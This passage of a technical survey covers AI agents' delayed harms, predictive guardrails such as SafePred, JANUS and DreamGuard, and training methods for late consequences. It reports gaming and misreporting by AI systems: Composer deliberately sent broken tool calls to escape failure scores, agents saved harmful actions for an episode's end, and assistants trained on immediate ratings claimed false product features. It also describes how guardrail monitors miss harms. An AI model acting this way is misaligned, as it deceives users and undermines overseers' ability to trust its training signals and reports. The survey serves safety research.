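Suppose the company had used one of these devices on 1 March. For the waiting periods, assume the job moves files to a holding area instead of deleting them, and that the 14-day backups also cover this area.

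| Device | Setting | Does the company still have every file on 30 June? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | One server, then all servers after 24 quiet hours | No, and the job now runs on every server |
| Long observation window | 21 days | Only if somebody objects to the first deletions |
| Confirm or revert | 10 minutes | No, because the agent confirms after its clean test run |
| Expiry | 7 days, with no automatic renewal | Yes |
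| Waiting period | 30 days | No, it has lost the files from before mid-April |
| Waiting period | 90 days | Yes, but the first loss would follow on 3 July |
| Compensation | Restore files from the backups | No, because nobody asks in time |
| Undo after a failed attempt | Until the session ends | No, because nothing fails |

Surprisingly, the 21-day window can miss the problem even though it includes the first deletions, because they look exactly like what the job is supposed to do. Error rates stay normal and the disk has more free space. An alarm would go off only if somebody had configured it with the requirement that the company keep these files.

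Rollback and compensation both depend on the company knowing that there is damage. It could reverse the damage completely only until about 4 April. The 90-day waiting period allows much more time for somebody to find out, but the audit comes only three days before the first permanent loss, and an audit in August would have been too late.

Expiry is the only measure in the table that prevents the loss without anyone having to recognise the danger or ask for a file. Its drawback is that the disk fills up again, so somebody will want to renew the job.

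If the job needs a new approval every seven days, the approval on 15 March is the first to cover a deletion, so the deletion can be checked then. The renewal request could list the files that the job will delete before the next renewal, which the system can work out from their dates. If an employee approves the request without reading the list, the job will still delete the files. The system could reduce that risk by comparing the list with the company's record-keeping duties and refusing to renew the job if they conflict.

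## Language models as forecasters of late consequences

An administrator can work out from the nightly cleanup command, the file dates and the backup settings that the company will permanently lose its first files around 4 April. A language model can read the same text, and it can write a sentence about next month as quickly as one about the next minute. Several research groups have therefore built *predictive guardrails*, which forecast the consequences of an agent's proposed action before ordinary software carries it out. Older guardrails are mostly *reactive*, meaning they judge only whether the action looks dangerous in the present situation.

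### How SafePred checks an action

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In its motivating example, an agent changes the computer's own version of Python so that one project will run. The project works, but other services that relied on the old version break, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

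Before the agent starts, a language model turns written safety rules into a list of policies. The list also includes a general policy that every action must serve the user's task. SafePred then handles each step as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A second language model, which acts as the world model, receives the action, a text description of the screen, the user's request, the agent's plan, the policies and up to seven recent steps.
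3. The world model predicts how the screen will change right after the action.
4. It also writes a summary of the long-term effects, such as whether the action moves the task forward, blocks later steps or changes something irreversibly.
5. It compares both predictions with the policies and lists those that the action would violate. The list determines a risk score.
6. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the world model explains the danger and suggests alternatives, the agent revises its action and its plan, and the check starts again.

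In one test, an agent needed an administrator's password to run a script. The world model predicted that the agent would type the placeholder "password", which could later turn up in logs or shared code. After the warning, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for a person to enter the password.

SafePred's algorithm limits the number of revisions but does not specify what happens when the agent has used them all. A predictive safety filter would then switch to its stored backup plan, but SafePred has no such plan.

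### A summary instead of a simulation

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for not predicting each future screen in turn. First, world models usually learn to predict only one step, and their predictions become less accurate over several steps, a problem for every planner that relies on an imperfect model. Second, a change in the surroundings or a malicious instruction on a web page can create a danger at any moment, so simulating the next few steps cannot cover such dangers in advance.

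A direct summary suits long delays because the model can predict what happens on 4 April without working through the 34 days of server activity before it. If one of the policies required the company to keep its records for seven years, the model could immediately compare that policy with the 30-day limit in the deletion command.

But SafePred prompts the model for long-term consequences "on the task objective". The cleanup job serves its objective well, since it frees disk space every night. Only the question about irreversible changes, or a policy about records, would lead the model to consider the lost files. In a sample output from Chen and colleagues, the agent is about to give up on a text-editing task, and the only long-term impact given is that the task will remain unfinished.

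The forecast also depends on the model's input. If the agent listed the files' dates eight steps earlier, those dates are no longer in the input. The input may never have included the length of the backup period.

### Recounting SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. The largest improvement came on WASP, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in web pages. The share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies rose from 54.8% to 97.6%, and the share it completed rose from 63.1% to 97.6%. However, the researchers class all of these risks as short-term.

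The evidence about late consequences comes from 44 of the 100 tasks the researchers used from OS-Harm, a benchmark that uses ordinary desktop programs. The 44 consist of 22 tasks in two versions each. The researchers chose tasks in which a mistake could hide future problems, weaken security invisibly, make later audits harder or replace the real goal with a score. Such mistakes include storing a password as plain text and writing a program that passes its tests by returning the expected answers.

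The percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Protection | Followed the policies (of 44) | Completed the task (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 |
| General safety instructions | 44 | 1 |
| Policies shown to the agent | 41 | 8 |
| HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail | 41 | 3 |
| SafePred without the long-term forecast | 41 | 10 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 |

The last number corrects the 35.0% success rate that Chen and colleagues list for SafePred on these tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that rate (15 would be 34.1% and 16 would be 36.4%), but it matches SafePred's success rate on all 100 tasks. SafePred completed 35 tasks in total, and 24 of them were among the 56 short-term tasks, so it completed 11 of the other 44, or 25%.

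The long-term forecast therefore made a difference of three tasks in compliance and one in completion. If SafePred had no effect and three violations fell at random among all 88 runs, with and without it, all three would fall in the runs without it about 12% of the time. General safety instructions also prevented all three violations, but the agent then completed almost nothing, whereas with SafePred it could still work.

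In these tests, a language model judged the agent's actions without waiting for their consequences, so no password actually leaked. The results show how often the agent avoided actions that people already consider risky in the long run. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks lack delayed and cumulative harms, which makes it difficult to directly assess how well a guardrail forecasts them.

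The protection nearly doubled the number of tokens per task and tripled the average running time. With SafePred-8B, a smaller world model trained on about 1,500 forecasts by larger models, the agent followed the policies in 94% of the OS-Harm tasks. But the training forecasts also came from OS-Harm, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

### Models trained to forecast danger

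SafePred can use a general-purpose language model without further training. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a guardrail model, VANGUARD, to summarise what will probably happen in the rest of the agent's session, then use that summary to judge whether the session so far is safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Training rewards a summary both for resembling what actually followed and for leading to a correct judgment. When the researchers rewarded only one of these, the guardrail let more harm through and the agent completed far fewer harmless tasks.

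Across four benchmarks, unguarded agents ended in an unsafe result in an average of 39.7% of runs. Six other guardrails reduced this to 23.0% on average, and VANGUARD reduced it to 7.1%. VANGUARD's largest reduction, from 84.2% to 7.5%, was on *LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents' planning mistakes in many-step tasks. However, a guardrail that blocked every action would have scored 0%, and Xiong and colleagues report no completion rate for this benchmark. On AgentDojo, where they measured both unsafe results and task completion, the agent completed 68.0% of harmless tasks with or without VANGUARD.

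One of their experiments gives the best evidence so far that the content of a forecast can matter. On LPS-Bench, the rate of unsafe results was:

- 16.3% when VANGUARD judged each session without writing a summary first
- 7.5% when it used its own summary
- 5.3% when it received a summary of what really happened next

VANGUARD was trained to judge with a summary, so testing it without one may explain part of the first difference. But a version that was never trained to forecast did even worse, at 21.1%.

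Early warnings were much less reliable. When VANGUARD saw only the first quarter of each session, 49.8% of the LPS-Bench runs ended in an unsafe result, compared with 27.9% when it saw the first half. The futures it learned from were also artificial, because a language model had invented the tools' replies in the training sessions. Real servers may behave differently.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts in numbers rather than text. Its guardrail summarises the session in a fixed-size list of numbers, which it updates after every step. From this list it predicts the next state and computes two scores. One estimates whether the proposed action is dangerous now, and the other whether the session is heading towards danger. A check takes about 25 milliseconds on average, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

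The second score has a horizon built into its training. If the first dangerous action comes at step $t^{\text{haz}}$, the target for an earlier step $t$ is

$$y_t = e^{-(t^{\text{haz}}-t-1)/\rho} \quad \text{if } t^{\text{haz}}-t \leq K,$$

and zero if the danger is more than $K$ steps away. The constant $\rho$ controls how quickly the target fades with distance. During training, an action that leads to danger $K+1$ steps later thus looks the same as a harmless one.

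On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which danger builds up gradually, DreamGuard intervened before the first dangerous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. That percentage matches 26 of 27 runs, so the test was probably small. DreamGuard was also trained on other runs from SafetyDrift. On ASSE-Security, which it was not trained on, it intervened early in only 34.8% of unsafe runs.

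SafePred did poorly in Lin and colleagues' comparison. On SafetyDrift, it flagged a smaller share of the unsafe runs (37.0%) than of the safe ones (44.4%). The tasks were not the screen-based ones it was designed for, which may explain part of the result.

### Does a forecast make an agent safer?

A guardrail can improve a safety score for reasons unrelated to its forecasts, for example because it interrupts the agent more often. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined the steps between a forecast and a safer action separately. They compared three arrangements:

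- **No forecast:** the agent acts on its own judgment.
- **Optional forecast:** the agent can ask a world model about an action and may ignore the answer.
- **Gate:** the world model checks the agent's actions before they happen. It blocks those it considers too risky, and the agent has to propose something else.

They used four acting models and two environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office tasks with rules about permissions and private information, and IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks. The same model normally served as both agent and forecaster. The results on the digital tasks, as scores from 0 to 100, were:

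| Acting model | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional forecast | Safety, gate | Completion, no forecast | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate raised the safety score of all four models but noticeably lowered completion for two. The optional forecast had no consistent effect. In the household tasks, the gate raised the share of runs that Gemini completed safely from 20.4% to 33.0%, but lowered GLM's share from 28.3% to 21.2%. The other two models' shares changed by less than two percentage points.

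Some of these differences are probably due to chance. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's share of safe successes was 22.0% when it could ask for a forecast and 27.5% when it could not, but it never asked for one, so forecasts cannot have caused the difference. On the digital tasks, Qwen3.5-27B had safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of runs without forecasts. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points with the gate is therefore weak evidence that the gate helps, while the gains of 8 and 10 points for Qwen and GLM are more convincing.

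The choice of forecaster also mattered. When Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked Qwen's actions, the gate raised Qwen's safety score by only 2.7 or 3.7 points. The optional forecast lowered Qwen's safety score with all three forecasters.

One possible reason is that agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission. In one run, an agent had prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast because filing the report could not be undone. The forecast listed no violations, the agent filed the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

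The gate used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as running without a forecast on the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks, because every blocked action led to a new proposal and a new check.

### Forecasts several actions ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven forecasting models on recorded sessions. Each model was given a session up to some point, plus the next action, and had to predict whether that action and the ones after it would be risky. Counting the given action as the first, the predictions went up to the sixth action in digital tasks and the third in household tasks.

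The most useful measure in these tests is *recall*, the share of risky actions that the model identifies. Accuracy is misleading when danger is rare. If one action in ten is risky, a model that never gives a warning is right 90% of the time but has a recall of zero. Accuracy often stayed fairly steady over longer horizons, but several models' recall dropped sharply after the first action, and they also became worse at naming the violated policy.

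The decline in recall varied by model and task. For Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks, recall was lower at every later action than at the first, regardless of which policies the model received or how it made the forecast. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, had comparatively stable recall when it judged the later action directly. In the household tasks, recall sometimes recovered at later actions.

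These results do not measure how well the models understand the consequences of one action. Predicting whether the fourth action from now will be risky also requires predicting what the agent will choose to do, and the recorded session shows only one of the ways the agent could have continued. Each label also covers only a single action, so if the agent publishes private data in its third action and sends a harmless message in its fourth, the fourth is labeled "no risk" even though the data are still public.

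### Replacing the forecast with nonsense

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use the content of a forecast by altering the forecasts before the gate and the agent received them. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark about folders in the workspace. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

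The forecast could still have been useful, because the unrelated text replaced only its explanation. The gate still received the original judgment of whether the action was risky, so it could block dangerous actions. The agent no longer received the real explanation, and it completed less. Gemini-3.7-Flash did worse on both scores without that explanation, so the content did help that model.

Another version reversed the judgment, so the gate blocked actions that the forecaster considered safe and allowed those it considered risky. In a third, the researchers carried out the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the real result in place of a forecast. The table gives the safety score first and the completion score second:

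| Information for the gate | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no gate) | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Result of a trial run | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

With the reversed forecast, agents scored highest on safety because they got almost nothing done. An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so safety scores should be read alongside completion scores.

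The trial run improved Gemini's safety score by 10 points over the normal forecast without reducing completion, but it did not help the other two. Even if a trial run accurately shows the result of one action, later actions can still go wrong. A trial run also would not help with a delayed effect. For the command that schedules the cleanup job, it would show that the scheduler accepted the job and that every file is still there.

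In one simulated household run, a correct warning failed to stop a dangerous action. The agent proposed pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip first. The simulated strip had no switch, so the agent's attempt failed, and it proposed pouring again. The forecaster predicted the same danger but scored the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour. The run failed both its safety check and its task.

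### What remains of the case for SafePred

Zhao and colleagues' findings do not refute the strong results on WASP, because their experiments differed from SafePred's. They based their gate on SafePred but tested it on other tasks and with other models, and it makes an agent revise its next action but not its plan. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SafePred's agent followed the policies in all 44 long-term tasks and completed 11 of them. Without plan revision, it followed the policies in 41 and completed 9.

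The newer study, by Zhao and colleagues, refutes the expectation that forecasts will generally make agents both safer and more successful. It also offers little support for Chen and colleagues' preference for a direct summary, because whether direct forecasts did better than forecasts built up action by action depended on the model, the measure and the horizon.

Neither study used the strongest models of December 2026. Zhao and colleagues chose mostly small or fast ones, and GPT-5.6-Terra is less powerful and less expensive than GPT-5.6-Sol. A stronger model might well have higher recall, but the tests would still measure very little of the harm that occurs after an agent has stopped.

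### Later actions and later events

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a horizon of six means the agent's sixth action, counting the one under review as the first. Suppose the recorded sessions included the cleanup agent's. After scheduling the job, the agent runs it once, checks the disk, reports to the user and stops. None of these later actions deletes a needed file, so the correct label for each is "no risk". A forecast of the April loss would therefore count as a false alarm, and a forecaster that missed the loss would receive a perfect score.

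JANUS has the same limit, because VANGUARD learns to summarise only the rest of the session. In DreamGuard's training data, the danger is always an action the agent proposes.

LPS-Bench partly avoids the problem by judging decisions. Each of its 570 cases, based on 65 scenarios, has its own safety criteria. All 13 agents tested showed persistent failures. A criterion could require an agent to check the company's record-keeping duties before scheduling a deletion, and the cleanup agent would then fail on 1 March. Such criteria cover only the delayed harms that somebody thought of when writing the case, so they can't show whether a forecaster would find others.

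Jin and colleagues replay weeks of news and market data in ReLiveGym, an environment with a moving clock, which LPS-Bench lacks. Its eight tasks include sending a daily digest and giving an alert before a market price moves. Agents decide when to wake up, and one of their failures was a true delayed effect. An agent based on Claude Haiku delivered its digests normally for a week, then set a timer to sleep for three weeks and tried to send the missing digests on the last day. A check made just after it set the timer would have found no digests missing.

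But ReLiveGym scores whether an agent's reports and alerts are correct and on time. The news and prices are also recordings, so an agent cannot damage them.

Most tests of agents that use a computer have no such clock. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) lists nine well-known ones, including OSWorld and WebArena, that alternate strictly between one observation and one action. Three recent projects come closer to what is missing:

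- *SCLATE* (2026) is a system for testing agents that learn over time. Its simulated clock can trigger scheduled background jobs and changes in the world between the agent's tasks.
- *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) puts agents in charge of six simulated businesses. It uses replays to test the consequences of actions that an agent failed to take, and distinguishes between recording a problem, acting on it and improving profit. The agent stays in charge from quarter to quarter, however, so it can still respond.
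- *SynthDCB* (2026) tests the control of simulated devices. When the agent declares that it has finished, the simulation of some tasks continues to a fixed time without it.

The last of these is an inaction rollout used as a test, and it applies almost directly to the cleanup job. An evaluator could let an agent finish its work on a simulated server, run the scheduler and the backup system on to 30 June, and compare what happened with what a guardrail had predicted on 1 March. The evaluator could then measure recall on harms that occur one day, one month or one year after the agent stops. None of the guardrail studies measured it that way, so nobody knows how many such harms SafePred or its successors would miss.

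The fixed end time brings back the horizon problem, since a simulation that ends on 30 June cannot show a harm that occurs in July. *SynthDCB* also states that its rules describe simplified behaviour, not calibrated physics. A simulated server will likewise contain only the delayed effects that its designers built in.

### "No risk found" and a safe final state

Even if a future guardrail passed such a test with high recall, its approval of an action would still mean something different from a safety filter's approval.

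A predictive safety filter blocks a proposed action if it finds no safe plan, even if the solver simply ran out of time, so its oversights make it too strict. SafePred instead searches for a danger and allows the action if it finds none. This makes it unsafe when the model overlooks something or never received the relevant file dates. Certificates built from logs are cautious like the filter, since they assume the worst about any call with too few observations.

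A guardrail's approval is still evidence of safety, and its strength depends on how often the guardrail misses a danger. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard flagged 77.2% of the unsafe runs and 9.8% of the safe ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are unsafe. DreamGuard would approve about 11 of them and 857 of the 950 safe runs. Its approval therefore lowers the chance that a run is unsafe from 5% to about 1.3%.

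That is useful, but the figure holds only for dangers similar to those in the test. It also assumes one decision per run, whereas the agent at the power strip needed two attempts. If a guardrail misses a dangerous action 10% of the time and the agent proposes it five times, the chance that it gets through at least once is 41%, provided the misses are independent.

"No risk found" means that the model found no way in which the action could lead to harm. Showing that a plan ends in a safe state is a stronger claim, because it requires ruling out harm at every later time. Control engineers can do this with an invariant set, which reduces the problem to checking a single step. A language model's summary may mention the whole future in one sentence, but it gives no reason why the future beyond the listed effects should be safe.

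For the same reason, warnings are easier to check than approvals. If a guardrail predicts on 1 March that the job will delete the first files around 21 March, an engineer can take a minute to compare that prediction with the dates in the folder and the 30-day limit. If it reports no risk, the engineer has no specific claim to check and would have to repeat the whole search.

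## Training on feedback that arrives before the consequences

Besides using a guardrail to check an agent from outside, developers can also try to train the agent itself to avoid delayed harm. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. This training can discourage a harm only if the harm affects the score.

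### What an episode leaves out

One attempt is an *episode*. If an agent receives the reward $r_{t+1}$ after step $t$ and the episode ends at step $T$, its *return* from step $t$ onwards is

$$G_{t:T} = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} r_T,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The sum has no term for anything after $T$.

Suppose an agent can finish a task in two ways. A shortcut earns a reward of 1 but has a 0.3 probability of causing a loss of 10 three weeks later. A careful method causes no loss but takes longer and earns only 0.8. Every episode lasts an hour, and we ignore discounting.

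| Method | Recorded return | Expected return, including the later loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | $1 - 0.3 \times 10 = -2$ |
| Careful method | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the agent uses each method half the time, the average recorded return is 0.9. The shortcut scores above average, so training makes it more common. If the later loss were included, the average would be −0.6 and training would favour the careful method. More one-hour episodes would not help, because the shortcut would score 1 in all of them.

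An agent that knows how much time is left in an episode can learn to save a harmful action for the last step. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. At each step, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. It earns 1 point for the jump but loses 1 point at every later step in the trap. In an episode of ten steps, jumping at the first step gives a return of −8 and jumping at the last gives 1.

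They saw similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot that earned rewards for moving forward. When it could observe the remaining time in its 300-step episodes, it learned to leap forward just before the end. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

### Adding a value when time runs out

This behaviour is correct if the task really ends at the time limit. Often, though, the limit exists only because short episodes let the agent practise from many different starting points. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues add the estimated value of the last state, a method they call *partial-episode bootstrapping*. The value of a state $s$ at time $t$ then becomes

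$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\, v(S_T) \mid S_t = s\right],$$

where $S_T$ is the state when time runs out and $v(S_T)$ is the return the agent can expect from there on. If the episode ends for a real reason, such as the robot falling over, the added value is zero.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying in the trap forever is worth $-1/(1-0.99) = -100$, so jumping is worth $1 - 0.99 \times 100 = -98$, even at the last step.

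With this change, the one-legged robot, trained on episodes of only 200 steps, learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. When both methods were trained on 300-step episodes, the changed method did far better than the standard one, which adds nothing at the time limit.

The added value resembles a terminal safe set because both use the last state to account for everything that happens later. But the value is only an estimate from data, and a large enough reward can outweigh it, just as it can outweigh the penalty for unsafe final states in the robot-arm simulations.

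A bad estimate of future reward can be worse than none. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent to operate Android phones. When a crash or similar fault cut an episode short, they could either count future reward as zero or add its estimated value. The agent learned faster and completed more tasks with zero. The researchers suggest that a predictable, pessimistic error may be safer than an unreliable estimate. Zero was pessimistic in their tests because returns ranged from 0 to 1, but it is optimistic if an action can cause a loss later.

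### When the data contain no late harm

In the shortcut example, the correct value to add at the end of the hour is $0.3 \times (-10) = -3$. But recording stops before any loss occurs, so every recorded reward after the shortcut is zero. An estimate of zero therefore fits the training data perfectly, and the score for the shortcut remains 1.

Starting some episodes later is one way to supply the missing data. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states so that short episodes cover more situations. For the cleanup job, some episodes could start on 3 April with the job already scheduled, a day before the first permanent loss. Overlapping episodes with earlier starting dates could then carry the low value back to 1 March. The training's designers would need to have thought of such jobs.

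The estimate must also distinguish between the two final states. Suppose the later losses are in the data but the state doesn't include the pending job. If half the episodes used the shortcut, the estimated value after either method would be the average of −3 and 0, or −1.5. The shortcut would score −0.5 and the careful method −0.7, so training would still favour the shortcut.

### Judging advice after its consequences

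Many language models learn from people's judgments of their answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that somebody who immediately judges an answer has to predict its consequences, and that the answer can distort this prediction. If a shopping assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer is pleased until the television arrives. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the assistant for raising false hopes.

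Their alternative, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome first:

1. A simulated customer asks the assistant about three products, whose features only the assistant can see.
2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
4. The evaluator compares two such conversations in the light of their outcomes, and training favours the assistant's behaviour in the better one.

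The researchers measured the real benefit to the customer separately. It is −1 if the product does not meet the requirement and 0 if the customer buys nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. One of the assistants they trained, based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Feedback during training | Customer satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Real benefit (−1 to 1) |
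|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by a model with 70 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

They then tested two versions of a newer assistant, one trained on immediate feedback and one on hindsight feedback, with 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether their purchases met the requirement, they rated the immediate-feedback version 2.65 and the hindsight version 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the immediate-feedback version and 23% for the hindsight version.

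The weaker simulator still helped. Liang and colleagues explain that its errors do not depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence those errors. But if a simulator leaves out a consequence, hindsight adds no information about it.

This independence would be hard to preserve for an agent that acts through tools. The assistant affects the outcome only through the customer's choice, so the simulator does not need to read the assistant's claims. But a simulator would have to read the cleanup agent's commands to predict their results. The agent could then learn to prefer commands whose harm the simulator fails to predict, much as a planner exploits errors in its model.

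Hindsight has a horizon too. Liang and colleagues prove that if the simulation covers $N$ steps, the estimated difference in benefit between two assistants is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 458 steps to bring this limit below the range of a single step's reward. Their shopping tests needed only one short simulation per purchase, and they note that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate ones.

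Other papers score text by simulating what follows. *CollabLLM* (2025) rewards a reply according to the conversations it might lead to. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) trains models with projections of long-term consequences and reports an average win rate of over 70% against the strongest alternative.

### Training an agent on a 90-day result

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* describes the closest experiment with a tool-using agent. The agent buys fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. In some versions, restaurants that receive too little reduce their orders over the following weeks. The agent can prevent this by switching on protection, which covers shortfalls with emergency purchases at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

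The researchers first rewarded the agent for individual decisions about restocking onions. Its score on these decisions rose, but its profit over 90 days fell. Large onion orders could exceed the storage space, and they used cash that the business needed for other products.

The designers then scored the agent on profit at the end of the 90 days. To discourage it from neglecting customers near the end, they deducted 28 days of expected losses from restaurants that had reduced their orders. They also wrote off stock that would spoil before anyone bought it. These deductions serve the same purpose as Pardo and colleagues' value of the last state, but the designers calculated them from known rules.

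Each training attempt started partway through a recorded run by a stronger model. The program restored the run to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and the agent, Qwen3.8-27B, made four separate attempts to continue from there to the end. An attempt scored 1 if it finished with more profit than the recorded run and 0 otherwise.

After only 64 such attempts, the researchers tested the agent on a business it had not encountered before, with the same instructions before and after training:

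| Measure, over 12 runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times the agent switched protection off, per run | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Runs that lost more than $10,000 | 3 | 1 |

The gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it may be due to chance. The change in behaviour is clearer. Training made the agent keep its protection on more consistently, but it barely changed how often the agent recognised in its reasoning that empty shelves hide demand (84.7% before and 85.6% after).

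Even this kind of training can miss rare harm. If 1% of attempts lead to disaster, there is a 53% chance that none of 64 attempts will.

### Running the clock on before scoring

The wholesaler's agent still works every day until the end. To train an agent on the harm it leaves behind, an environment would have to stop the agent, let its scheduled jobs run and only then calculate the score.

*SCLATE* already has most of what is needed to train agents on delayed consequences. Its simulated clock can trigger an agent's scheduled jobs and jumps ahead when nothing is happening, so a test covering 40 calendar days took a median of 5.9 hours. The researchers also used the system to train a small model, whose accuracy on later, unfamiliar days rose by up to 11.8 percentage points. But they graded the model's work on the tasks it received, not on damage that appeared later.

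*SentinelBench* (2026), a test for agents that monitor websites over long periods, cancels all remaining scheduled events when an agent reports that it has finished. To show the delayed consequences of the agent's actions, the environment would need to keep running those events.

Real users can provide later feedback without a simulator. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its agent, Composer, on signals such as whether edits stay in the user's code. In a test on live users, edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Most of this feedback arrives within an hour, far too early to reflect a deletion that starts after 20 days.

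Composer also learned to exploit a gap in its feedback. The training system discarded attempts with an invalid tool call, so the agent deliberately sent broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting those attempts as failures. A similar gap exists when a training episode ends before the agent's actions cause harm, and training can push an agent to exploit this gap even if the agent doesn't understand it.

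Several recent tests measure delayed harms that training could use as feedback. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a simulated company for 500 days, and its mistakes later drive away customers and damage the company's reputation. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) finds that building on an agent's code often makes the next change take more work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compares how agents perform on 1,996 later maintenance tasks, each done once on code that agents had previously changed and once on code that developers had previously changed.

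Little work goes further than this. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to train a tool-using agent by stopping it, advancing the clock by weeks, and lowering its score for the damage it left behind.

### Teaching forecasts or habits

Developers could train agents to forecast the delayed effects of their actions, or to follow a closing routine that needs no forecast. In that routine, the agent would list its pending jobs before finishing, then cancel each one or hand it over to someone who accepts it. No study has compared the two approaches on delayed harm, so the case for either rests partly on argument rather than evidence.

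Agents are currently trained mostly to forecast the next step, which is too early to show the cleanup job's harm. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains an agent to predict the next state before it learns its tasks. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) teaches prediction and tasks together, using the results that training attempts already contain. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *R-WoM* that language models do not reliably simulate their surroundings over long horizons, which makes longer forecasts harder to teach. A model can also learn from other models' forecasts, as SafePred's smaller guardrail did, but it may then copy their omissions.

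Better forecasts also do not guarantee better actions. In the wholesaler tests, nine leading models went through a total of 323 periods in which poor deliveries drove customers away. The models wrote down this connection in 69 of those periods, but they also protected all customers within three days in only 12 of those 69. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues observed an agent, Ash, that could name the problems with endless background programs but left its own running.

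A closing routine is easier to reward because an evaluator can check it before the episode ends. Suppose the shortcut in the earlier example leaves a pending job and the careful method does not. If the agent loses more than 0.2 points for every job left without an owner or an expiry date, the careful method scores higher. Nobody has to know that the shortcut has a 0.3 probability of causing a loss of 10 in three weeks.

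Beechey and colleagues provide some evidence that agents can learn such habits. In one of their experiments, four of the eight phone tasks ended with a cleanup phase, in which the agent had to restore the phone to a neutral state, for example by deleting a file it had created. The agent got better at cleaning up during training, and its success on the main tasks was about the same as without the cleanup phases. However, the environment started the cleanup phase. The experiment does not show that an agent would clean up without being told to, or that it would find a forgotten background job.

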